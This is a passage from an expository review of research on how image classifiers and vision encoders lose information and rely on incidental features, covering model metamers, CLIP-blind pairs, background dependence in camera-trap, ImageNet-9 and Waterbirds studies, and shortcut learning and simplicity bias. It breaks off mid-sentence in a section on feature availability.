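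Excessive invariance also occurs in a network that discards nothing until its last step, so the shortage of dimensions cannot be the whole explanation. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an image classifier entirely from reversible layers. Its output has as many numbers as its input, but the classifier uses only 1,000 of them, as scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 29.5%, close to the 30.4% of ResNet-18, an ordinary network.

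Because the layers are reversible, the researchers could combine the class scores of one photo with the ignored numbers of another and recover the corresponding image. It looks like the photo that supplied the ignored numbers, but all 1,000 class scores, and therefore all the percentages, exactly match the other photo's. ResNet-152, a conventional network, showed approximately the same failure. The class scores evidently contained little of what people use to tell the classes apart.

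The researchers used a simpler task to locate the missing information. They trained a network to classify points in 100 dimensions by which of two spheres they lay on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 10. The network reached 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its answer. A second classifier, trained on the ignored numbers, did not have this fault. The network therefore contained the essential feature, distance from the centre, but its class scores did not fully depend on it.

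Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards a high probability for the right class. Let y be the label, x the input, s the class scores and n the ignored numbers, and let I measure how much one quantity reveals about another. For a reversible network,

I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s).

The last term is the information about the label that the ignored numbers add once the scores are known. Training raises I(y; s). When a few features already predict the training labels, the last term is close to zero on those examples, and training doesn't reward the network for using more features. Excessive invariance can therefore result from a shortcut, because a rule that works on the training data lets the network ignore everything else. The paper's remedy is an extra objective that penalises any information about the label in the ignored numbers.

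### Model metamers

In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical. Feather and colleagues applied the idea to networks. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activations at some stage of a network as a natural one, but may otherwise differ from it. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should still recognise the metamer as the same kind of thing.

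The experiments covered ten standard image networks and two speech networks, with about 20 participants per experiment. People sorted images into 16 categories or picked the spoken word from 793 possibilities. They recognised metamers from early network stages well. For the latest stages, their performance on images was close to chance, and many of the metamers looked or sounded like noise, although the networks classified them the same way as the originals.

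The cone effect cannot account for this. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same class as the original and its activations matched the original's far more closely than those of two randomly chosen natural inputs match each other. Reliance on texture does not explain the result either. Training on pictures with altered textures makes networks depend more on shape, but the metamers of two networks trained this way were just as hard to recognise. Four self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, gave similar results to the supervised ones.

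Other networks usually failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too. If naming objects required these losses, networks that had learned the same task would share them, so much of what is lost seems to depend on the individual network. People might also have invariances of their own, but nobody can test this directly without access to the brain's internal responses. Several changes to training and architecture made the metamers more recognisable, so losses on this scale are avoidable.

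One of those changes was adversarial training, in which the network also learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes, paired with their original labels. In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) showed people an image that had the same representation as a target photo and asked whether it looked more like the target or like the noise the search had started from. People chose the target 5% of the time for a standard ResNet-50 and 99.5% of the time for an adversarially trained one.

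These percentages depend heavily on the search method. When Nanda and colleagues favoured natural-looking images, even the standard network's results showed traces of the target. Agreement with people fell close to zero for every network, including the adversarially trained ones, when the search favoured images that look unlike the target. Images with the same representation can be recognisable or unrecognisable, and each experiment samples only some of them. No single percentage therefore measures how much a network ignores, though comparing networks under a neutral search is still informative.

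### Matching embeddings and paths between unrelated images

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "goose", but people see a dog in it. If we compare the picture with an ordinary photo of the dog, the classifier wrongly changed its label because of a difference that people cannot see. If we compare it with a photo of a goose, the classifier wrongly kept the same label even though the whole animal was replaced. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that both descriptions can fit the same picture, depending on the reference image.

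Salman, Bin Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, studied ImageBind, a model that places images, text and sound in one embedding space. Its image encoder reduces each image from 150,528 numbers to 1,024. For every image they tried, a change too small to notice could make its embedding nearly match that of any other image they chose. After such changes, pictures of a church, golf carts and a cauliflower had nearly the same embedding as a picture of a boy with a fish, and ImageBind classified them as that fish. The effect also appeared in other transformer encoders, including BEiT and Swin.

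The paper attributes these sets of images to the null space, the directions of change that the encoder ignores, but its measurements only partly support this. Changes in the null space hardly moved the embedding, as expected. The changes that produced the matches moved it about 10,000 times as fast as those did, and 100 times as fast as a change in a random direction. The matches therefore came from the encoder's extreme sensitivity to some changes, not from the null space. They still show that images with equal embeddings can look different, and any classifier that receives only the embedding will be unable to tell such images apart.

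Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) studied whole regions of images that a classifier treats alike in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*. They took about 1,000 photos from ImageNet and paired each with five unrelated target photos. They then found images that were almost indistinguishable from the targets but that a ResNet-50 still assigned to the class of the starting photo. The average structural similarity between these images and their targets was 0.99, where 1 means identical.

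The network's confidence also stayed high along the whole straight line between the starting photo and the final image, averaging 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the starting photos. By contrast, confidence drops almost to zero on a straight line between an ordinary adversarial example (an image altered slightly to change a network's answer) and a real photo of the class it is mistaken for. The region assigned to "goose" therefore resembles a star, with thin arms that reach towards dogs, meerkats and cleavers.

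Such arms are possible because confidence in one class is a single number. At a typical point in a space of d dimensions, d − 1 directions leave that confidence unchanged to first order, so one can nearly always move towards another image while holding it constant. Constant confidence is weaker evidence of lost information than a matching embedding, because the embedding may change considerably along the path. But a simple repair is unlikely because there are so many arms. Training the network to separate geese from dogs, for example, would remove some of them but leave those that lead to every other class.

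### The trade-off between sensitivity and invariance

Training a network to be less sensitive to small changes in an image can make it too invariant, so that it also ignores changes that matter. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the argument. Suppose training makes the network ignore all changes up to size ε, and let ε* be the size of the smallest change that alters the right answer for an image. If ε is larger than ε*, the network must ignore at least one change that matters, but if ε is smaller, harmless changes larger than ε can still fool it.

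One could escape the dilemma with a measure under which every harmless change to an input is smaller than every change that matters. Pixel distance does not meet this requirement, because replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple can move a photo as far from the original as adding faint random noise. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing the right measure is as hard as solving the recognition task, because a classifier with such a measure could copy the label of the nearest example.

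The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. One network had a mathematical proof that its accuracy would be at least 87% even if every pixel changed by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 digits within this limit, and 40 people labelled a mixture of altered and original digits. The network kept the original label for 96% of the altered digits, but its labels matched people's labels for only 63%. For 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand, the match was 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter the right answer, whereas people saw some of the altered images as different digits.

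An excessively invariant network can still do well on ordinary test digits because the MNIST dataset is so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is generally a poor clue to whether a handwritten digit is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts an 8 fairly well, even after large changes to the pixels. This spurious correlation makes excessive invariance possible. Training on rotated and shifted digits improved agreement with people, but the strongly defended networks still did worse than an undefended one.

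This is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, because the experiments measure different things. The metamer studies compare a network's internal representations, whereas Tramèr and colleagues examine its final decisions within a fixed distance of an image. Both effects appear in the ResNet-50 experiments by Balasubramanian and colleagues. After adversarial training, the images at the ends of the arms sometimes showed visible traces of the starting photo, and their structural similarity to the targets fell from 0.99 to 0.92. But average confidence over the triangles between a starting photo and two such images rose from 0.56 to 0.83, so the network was insensitive to changes over a wider region. In the transformer DeiT-S, the same average fell from 0.68 to 0.59, so adversarial training does not always widen this region.

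### Natural photos that CLIP confuses

Networks can lose information about ordinary images, not only about model metamers, which no camera would produce. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Tong and colleagues searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a large web collection, for pairs of images whose CLIP embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose embeddings from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, had a similarity below 0.6. They called these "CLIP-blind pairs".

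The cone effect alone cannot produce such scores. Correcting for the average cosine of 0.47 that Liang and colleagues found would only lower 0.95 to about 0.91. (The two studies may have used different versions of CLIP, so the correction is approximate.)

The researchers wrote questions about a visible difference in each of 150 image pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers put the same questions to language models that accept images, and gave credit only when a model answered correctly for both images of a pair, so guessing would earn 25%. Only GPT-4V and Gemini, of the models tested, beat guessing. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP as their image encoder, tended to do poorly on the same kinds of visual difference as CLIP, and their accuracy across nine kinds correlated with CLIP's at above 0.7.

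A second test asked CLIP-type models to match two images with two captions, using 15 pairs for each kind of difference. OpenAI's original model, at the same resolution as the encoder used to find the pairs, matched 19.3% of them correctly. The best model reached 39.3%. A model with five billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the original, reached 33.3%. Larger models improved mainly on colour and the state of an object, and remained poor at orientation, counting and position.

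These pairs show that the problem occurs in natural images, but they don't show how often, because the researchers selected them for CLIP's failures. The researchers also used DINOv2 to decide which pairs looked different, and DINOv2 itself loses some visual information. Still, such pairs are not hard to find. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) describes another set, taken partly from the same images, whose pairs have obvious visual differences but CLIP similarities between 0.96 and 0.99.

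### Do newer encoders still do this?

Attempts to repair CLIP have brought modest gains. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) reports that aligning CLIP's image embeddings more closely with DINOv2's raised one model's score on the caption-matching test from 12.6% to 15.6%. The test has only 135 pairs, so the model got 21 right instead of 17, which hardly supports the paper's claim to have greatly overcome the problem. *un²CLIP* (2025), which retrains CLIP to capture more visual detail, did better on average than the original models and an earlier repair method.

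A larger test, *Same Space or Not* (2026), used 1,000 questions with four views of a scene, one of which contradicted the others. Each encoder's answer was the view with the lowest average cosine similarity to the other three. Nine CLIP encoders scored between 19.0% and 21.7%, and four vision transformers between 19.6% and 21.2%, all below the 25% expected from guessing. On "swap" questions, none of the 13 encoders reached 10%. Scores so far below chance suggest that the encoders reacted to differences between the views, but more strongly to the camera's position than to the contradiction. The camera's position is incidental to this task, where the essential feature is the arrangement of the scene.

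*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) reports that once a photo contains more than about six to eight objects, its embedding is no closer to the names of those objects than the embeddings of random noise are. Part of the reason is geometric. If an embedding were the sum of k equally long object vectors at right angles to one another, its cosine with each of them would be 1/√k, which is 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight. We should therefore expect a low score for each object even if the encoder has registered all of them.

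Artificial matches still occur, including in models trained without text. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) found that blank images with a few altered pixels could retrieve chosen photos in both vision-language and self-supervised encoders. A uniform offset cannot explain this, since it leaves rankings unchanged.

The encoder may still contain the missing detail. Transformer encoders compute a vector for each patch of the image and then combine these into one embedding. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compares small classifiers that use the combined vector with others that use a local part of the image's representation, in CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. On a benchmark that scores each image together with an altered version, the whole-image classifiers reached at most 8.7% (chance was 2.8%), while the local ones reached 93.5%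 to 99.2%. Most of the whole-image classifiers had near-perfect accuracy on the unaltered images, so a test using only those images would have missed the problem. A search system might be able to recover such details if it keeps the patch vectors, but not if it stores only the combined vector.

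## How much do image classifiers rely on the background?

Even when its encoder has kept every detail of an animal, a classifier can misidentify the animal by giving more weight to the background. This mistake requires only that backgrounds in the training photos help predict the label, so it can occur without the cone effect. Researchers have measured it most thoroughly in supervised classifiers.

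### Changing the background or removing the object

Experimenters can test whether a classifier relies on the background by changing the background behind an object, or by removing the object and keeping the rest of the image. If accuracy falls when the background changes, the classifier depended on the original background. If accuracy stays above chance when the object is removed, the classifier has learned to predict the label from the rest of the image.

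The toy classifier shows why these two tests can give different results. It labeled the cow on sand a camel because the sand was worth 3 points and the cow's shape only 2. If the cow's shape were worth 4 points, the classifier would label that photo correctly, but it would still label an empty pasture "cow".

Editing also damages the picture. Cutting out an animal leaves rough edges, and a blacked-out patch reveals the animal's size, which is a clue to what it is. A fair test needs either control images with the same damage or photos that need no editing.

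### Camera traps at new locations

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used unedited photos from camera traps, which biologists leave in one place to take pictures when they detect movement or body heat. The background hardly changes at one location but differs between locations. The dataset had 57,868 images from 20 locations in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. The researchers trained a network on photos from ten locations, then tested it on photos from the same ten on other days and on photos from nine new locations.

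| Input | Error at familiar locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Image cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The error rate more than doubled at new locations. The region and the species were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar, so unfamiliar animals can't explain the increase.

Cropping removes most of the scenery, and it cut the gap in error between familiar and new locations from 22 percentage points to 11. But the error at new locations was 2.2 times as high as at familiar ones for whole images and 2.4 times as high for crops, so the relative gap did not shrink, and something besides the scenery must contribute. The locations also differed in lighting, camera angle and type of camera, with some using infrared and others a white flash. The experiment shows that the classifier relied on features particular to a location,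 and the background is only one of them.

More photos from the same cameras helped only a little. When Beery and colleagues trained on all the cropped images instead of a quarter of them, accuracy at new locations rose from 80.6% to 83.4%.

Detecting animals transferred to new locations better than identifying their species did. A detector, which draws a box around each animal, had an average precision of about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones. Using its most confident result from each burst of frames raised this to about 85% at both. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, therefore proposed running a general animal detector first, then training a classifier on a smaller set of labelled images from the new region.

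### Swapped backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, isolated the background more strictly. They grouped ImageNet photos into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, fish and vehicle, to form a dataset called ImageNet-9. In some copies of the photos, they covered the object with repeated strips of the photo's own background. In others, they pasted the object onto the background of another photo, either from the same class or from a random one.

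Pasting degrades the images equally in both cases, so the difference in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds measures how much the classifier relies on the background. The results below are for two differently trained ResNet-50 models.

| Training data | Original photos | Background only | Pasted, same-class background | Pasted, random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of the nine classes | 96.3% | 43.6% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |
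| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 96.2% | 17.8% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |

Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy. The two networks are equally accurate on ordinary photos, so that accuracy doesn't show that one has more than twice the background gap of the other. Xiao and colleagues checked whether finer classes or more training data could explain the difference. Finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points and more data hardly changed it, so the researchers left the question open.

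For the network trained on all of ImageNet, pasting the object onto a new background lowered accuracy by 13.9 points even when the background came from the right class. Comparing original photos with random backgrounds would therefore have shown a drop of 19.9 points, more than three times the 6.0 that remain after subtracting the effect of pasting. This correction may slightly understate reliance on the background, since a penguin pasted into a jungle still counts as a bird on a "bird" background.

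Networks trained only on backgrounds classified about 40% to 50% of original photos correctly. Scenery probably doesn't account for all of that accuracy. A network trained only on cut-out objects classified about 23% of background-only images correctly, apparently because the covered area still revealed the object's size.

A background chosen to fool the classifier does far more harm than a random one. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one of the many available backgrounds made the classifier output the background's class. This is not the failure rate to expect in use, because a single misleading background is enough for an object to count. The most misleading insect background made the classifier label 52% of the non-insect objects as insects.

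In ordinary photos, the background misled a classifier trained on ImageNet-9 only about 3% of the time, and it seemed to help far more often. For about 35% of the photos, the classifier was right about the original but wrong once the object was pasted onto a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that it required the background in these cases. The 35% figure is probably too high. Even pasting objects onto backgrounds from the same class lowered this classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 73.8%, so the editing itself must have caused some of the errors.

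### Waterbirds and the worst group

An average over random backgrounds can hide a combination of object and background on which a classifier nearly always fails. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a benchmark called Waterbirds to expose such failures. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of forests. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind have a matching background, which gives these approximate group sizes:

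| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | 180 | 3,500 |

A ResNet-50 trained in the standard way had an average accuracy of 97.3% on new images, but only 60.0% on the group it classified worst. It had labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the weakness appeared only in testing.

The average accuracy is less impressive given how Sagawa and colleagues calculated it, weighting each group by its share of the training set. A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever there is water would average 95%, with a worst-group accuracy of zero. The trained network's average was only 2.3 points higher. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of the weight, so even a 40% error rate in that group would lower the average by less than half a point.

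Small changes to training can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on its worst group without much effect on its average accuracy. When training stopped after a single pass over the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

The researchers chose the 95% themselves, so Waterbirds shows how much harm a correlation of that strength can do, not how much classifiers rely on backgrounds in ordinary use. The same paper found a similar gap in photos of celebrities, where nobody had built in the correlation. A network that distinguished blond from dark hair was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% of the time for the worst combination of hair colour and gender.

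### Confident answers from a few pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that classifiers can also be confident about pixels that, unlike grass or water, look like nonsense to people. They define overinterpretation as finding strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain no meaningful features.

To find such pixels, they started with a full image and blanked out the pixel whose removal lowered the classifier's confidence in its answer the least. They repeated this until only 5% of the pixels remained. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of photos in ten classes. Each photo has 1,024 pixels, so about 51 were left. The results for a ResNet-18 were as follows.

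| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | Full images | 95.2% |
| Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full images | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The network trained on full images had slightly higher confidence on the selected pixels alone than on the full images. Four people who saw only the selected pixels classified 19.2% of the images correctly on average.

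Carter and colleagues call these patterns statistically valid because of the 95.0% in the table. New networks, including ones of other designs, learned from the selected pixels of the training images and then classified the selected pixels of unseen test images. They could not have done this if the pixels merely exploited a quirk of one trained network. The patterns therefore predict the labels throughout the benchmark, but they may not do so for photos from other sources. Overfitting normally shows up as poor test accuracy, but this problem doesn't, because the training and test images come from the same source.

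However, the 95.0% calls for caution, because the selection procedure had access to the whole of each image, including the test images, and kept the pixels that best supported the first network's answer. The positions of those pixels could carry information about that answer, which a new network could learn to use. Consistent with this, networks trained on full images scored only 26% to 29% on pixels that another ResNet-18 had selected. The experiment does show that a classifier can give a confident answer when the object is almost entirely gone. This is also a form of excessive invariance, since the answer stays the same when nearly everything that would justify it is removed.

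For ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used a faster selection method and kept 10% of the pixels. An Inception v3 network trained and tested on these pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for one using full images. The pixels sufficient for a confident answer clustered near the image borders, often away from the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and table, and for a panda they included bamboo. The researchers therefore describe border pixels as sufficient for training and testing on ImageNet.

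That description overstates the evidence. The accuracy test used the selected pixels wherever they were in the image, rather than only pixels from the border. A network trained and tested on a random 10% of pixels reached 64.5% accuracy, so careful selection added only 7 points. The preference for borders may also be partly due to the search method. On CIFAR-10, the faster method tended to select pixels near the edges of images, but the original method generally did not.

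### When the background is good evidence

Context can be legitimate evidence, and people use it too. Biologists who label camera-trap photos look at neighbouring frames when an animal is too dark or blurred to identify. The participants who saw only 5% of the pixels still did nearly twice as well as chance, presumably because colours helped, since blue sky suggests an airplane, a ship or a bird. Xiao and colleagues, citing earlier work by Antonio Torralba, accept that a background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted.

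Bayes' rule gives the weight that a background deserves. If cows and camels are equally common, and shape and ground are independent once the animal is fixed, then

odds of cow to camel = (odds from shape) × (odds from ground).

Suppose 95% of cows and 5% of camels stand on grass. Seeing grass then multiplies the odds of a cow by 19. If the animal is a blur whose shape favours camel by 2 to 1, the best guess is a cow, at 9.5 to 1. If the shape is clear and favours camel by 1,000 to 1, the best guess is a camel despite the grass, at about 53 to 1. A classifier that ignored the grass would make more mistakes on the blurred animals and gain nothing as long as the correlation held.

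If the classifier is used in a region where cows and camels graze on the same grass, the factor of 19 should become 1, and the blurred animal is probably a camel. The classifier cannot detect this change from the photo. The camera-trap classifier had much the same problem at its new locations.

So using the background is rational if the correlation persists and clear evidence from the object can still outweigh it. The ImageNet-9 results suggest that, in these classifiers, clear evidence from the object often failed to outweigh the background. Xiao and colleagues think these classifiers rely on backgrounds more than people do, because people can easily recognise the object in most ImageNet photos. They infer this from the photos and do not measure it.

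Their training experiments also give a rough estimate of how much accuracy a network loses by ignoring backgrounds. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds scored 73.2% on original photos, whereas one trained on the original photos scored 86.0%. Most of this gap of nearly 13 points came from training on pasted images, since a network trained on pasted objects with same-class backgrounds, which keep their link to the label, scored only 75.0%. Losing the background's information lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. In return, accuracy on random backgrounds rose from 53.6% to 71.5%. For these mostly clear objects, the background was legitimate evidence, but the network could largely do without it. The loss would presumably be larger for blurred or hidden objects.

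### Do more accurate classifiers depend on backgrounds less?

Xiao and colleagues state in their abstract that more accurate models tend to depend on backgrounds less. Their detailed results are more mixed, because the more accurate supervised models were better at classifying backgrounds alone but also lost less accuracy when the background changed.

In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet photos. When they covered the objects with white patches, the more accurate networks tended to label more of the photos correctly. ResNet-18, which was 74.3% accurate on the unaltered photos, labeled 0.89% of the covered ones correctly, and a much larger network with an accuracy of 87.4% labeled 5.88% correctly. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. But the more accurate networks also lost less accuracy when the researchers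 kept the objects and replaced the backgrounds with plain white or a texture.

The toy classifier that gave the cow's shape 4 points behaves the same way. It can still predict "cow" from the pasture when the cow is removed, but the background no longer outweighs an animal that is present. A better network can learn more about both objects and backgrounds, and it becomes more robust if its evidence from objects grows faster than its evidence from backgrounds.

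Whether this counts as depending less on the background is partly a matter of arithmetic. Xiao and colleagues trained five network designs on the nine classes, and their figures for the least and most accurate give these error rates:

| Accuracy on original photos | Error, same-class background | Error, random background | Increase | Share of errors due to the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.7% | 23.8% | 45.8% | 22.0 points | 48% |
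| 97.6% | 9.0% | 22.0% | 13.0 points | 59% |

The more accurate network made fewer errors due to the background, but these were a larger share of its total errors. The networks trained on all of ImageNet show a similar, weaker pattern. From the least to the most accurate of those five, the gap fell from 13.6 to 7.8 points, while the share of errors due to the swap rose from 31% to 35%. ResNet-50, which ranked third in accuracy, had the smallest gap, at 6.0 points. Higher accuracy reduced the harm from wrong backgrounds, but these figures don't show that it made classifiers rely more on the object.

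### What later tests have found

Most of these results date from 2018 to 2020, but researchers have since repeated the main tests on newer networks. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including transformers and vision-language models. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photos, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted in objects from other classes. Six representative models identified the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5.88% from the white patches, partly because a program that fills holes may add hints of the missing object. Xiao and colleagues avoided such programs for that reason, while Bersch and colleagues had people supervise the filling.

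In the newer test, Bersch and colleagues also measured how badly each object and background were mismatched, using the angle between the two classes' vectors in the last layer, averaged over ten classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily as the mismatch grew, by 9 to 19 points between the closest and the most distant pairs. CLIP followed the same trend. But some backgrounds, often scenes with human surroundings, had the opposite effect. The curve was also different when mismatch was measured by distance in WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of word meanings.

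Both older image collections are still used. *WildIng* (2026) tests wildlife recognition on the camera-trap photos, and *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) uses ImageNet-9 to test 24 existing classifiers and 48 newly trained ones. Newer training methods have not reliably narrowed the background gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports a larger gap for transformers with advanced pre-training, such as DINOv2, than for standard networks trained only on ImageNet.

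Bersch and colleagues also examined one transformer, ViT-B/16. In some of its mistakes, many of the vectors for individual image patches indicated the right object, but the combined vector used for the final answer did not. They raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points by using the patch vectors to re-rank the candidate answers, though only on the images they had used to develop the method.

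## Why does training keep features that are incidental to the task?

The background errors described above happened because training rewarded incidental features, and the explanations below concern this kind of training. A network may rely on incidental features even when an essential feature always predicts the correct answer.

### When the background is the better cue

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of cows and camels. The ground, grass or sand, matches the animal 95% of the time. The visible shape of the animal points to the right answer only 90% of the time, because some animals are blurred or partly hidden. If the two cues are independent once the animal is fixed, their evidence can be added up as log-odds:

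weight of the ground = ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

weight of the shape = ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20

When both cues indicate a cow, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a 99.4% probability of a cow. When the shape indicates a cow and the ground indicates a camel, the probability of a camel is 68%. The best possible classifier for these data therefore follows the ground whenever the cues conflict, which happens in 14% of the photos.

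This classifier is 95% accurate on photos from the same source as the training data. In a region where both animals are equally common on grass and sand, its accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only shape would be 90% accurate in both places. The first classifier's confidence does not reveal the problem. When the shape and background point to different animals, it still gives its answer a probability of 68%, but that answer is now right only 10% of the time.

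The labels do not show which cue the task is about, and more photos from the same source would only make the estimates of 95% and 90% more precise.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. The digits were also red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the part of the training set. On test images where the colour matched only 10% of the time, the network's accuracy was 23.7%. A network trained on grey versions of the digits reached 73.0%.

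Networks trained on photos can also combine cues roughly by addition. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined networks trained on Waterbirds, the benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The class scores for a photo were close to the sum of the scores for the background alone and the bird alone.

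### Shortcuts as a kind of decision rule

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies decision rules by the data they work on. Of the rules that fit the training data, some fail on new data from the same source because they have overfitted. The rules that work on this new data include both shortcuts and the intended rule. Shortcuts fail on data that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended rule still works.

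"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, so it had learned to use location. Counting white pixels would also have distinguished the training pictures, because the moons were smaller.

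The log-odds calculation does not explain why the network used location, since shape predicted the class equally well. The same problem arises with most photographs of animals. The animal is clearly visible, so its shape should be an almost perfect cue, and a classifier that had learned this cue would gain almost nothing from the background.

### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple rules, is a popular explanation for why networks work well on new data, but it can also favour incidental features. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this bias with features that each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity. They measured a feature's complexity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes using that feature alone. The simplest feature was positive for one class and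 negative for the other, so one cut was enough. In a "five-slab" feature, the classes alternated across five bands, which requires four cuts.

Each example had one simple feature and 49 complex (five-slab) features. Shuffling a feature's values among the examples breaks its link to the label, which makes it possible to test whether a trained network uses that feature. Networks of several designs were reduced to guessing when the simple feature was shuffled, but shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect on their answers. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex ones.

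The same thing happened with images that showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard networks, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on that task alone. The shortcut produced excessive invariance, because the trained networks ignored the lower half of the image.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when more complex features predict the labels better. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with one simple feature that could predict 95% of the labels and more complex "seven-slab" features that could each predict all of them. Test accuracy was 94% to 95%, and shuffling the simple feature reduced it to chance. Training accuracy was 98% or higher, so the networks had apparently memorised many of the exceptions to the simple feature's pattern without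 learning the better features.

Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about a network with one hidden layer, trained on one simple feature, one three-slab feature and many noise inputs. After a fixed number of training steps, the network's test error is close to zero, and its weights on the three-slab feature have hardly moved from their random starting values. The weights on the simple feature are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs.

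The evidence that simplicity bias can be this extreme comes mostly from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers used partly synthetic datasets because features are easier to define there. Shah and colleagues hypothesized that incidental features in real photos are usually the simpler ones, but they did not test this.

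### Availability and predictivity

A feature can be easy for a network to use without being simple in this sense. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input).

In one experiment, researchers created inputs from two features, an essential one that predicted the correct label 90% of the time and an incidental one that was no more accurate. They multiplied the incidental feature by a constant to make it easier for a network to pick up without changing how well it predicted the label. Because the two features were correlated, even the statistically best classifier could use the incidental one to some extent, so the researchers measured how much more a network relied on it than that classifier did.

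With a large enough multiplier, networks relied more on the incidental feature than on the essential one, even when the incidental feature was less predictive. This bias grew with the number of layers and was larger in networks with ReLU or a similar nonlinear function than in linear ones.

In photographs, the area that a feature covers may have the same effect as the multiplier. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of a coloured circle and a coloured square, the network relied too heavily on the larger shape. With a size ratio of four, this happened even when the larger shape's colour was the less predictive cue. The background usually covers more of a photo than the object does, which may explain why backgrounds influence networks so strongly.

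The researchers then tested this on bird photos in which the type of bird matched the label 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background or removing its colour raised this accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the synthetic examples because the experiment changed the availability of the background in realistic images.

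Hermann and colleagues also analysed the bias mathematically, for very wide networks with one hidden layer. If feature i has availability aᵢ and its average values in the two classes are +μᵢ and −μᵢ, with a variance of 1 within each class, then a ReLU network is more sensitive to feature 1 than to feature 2 when

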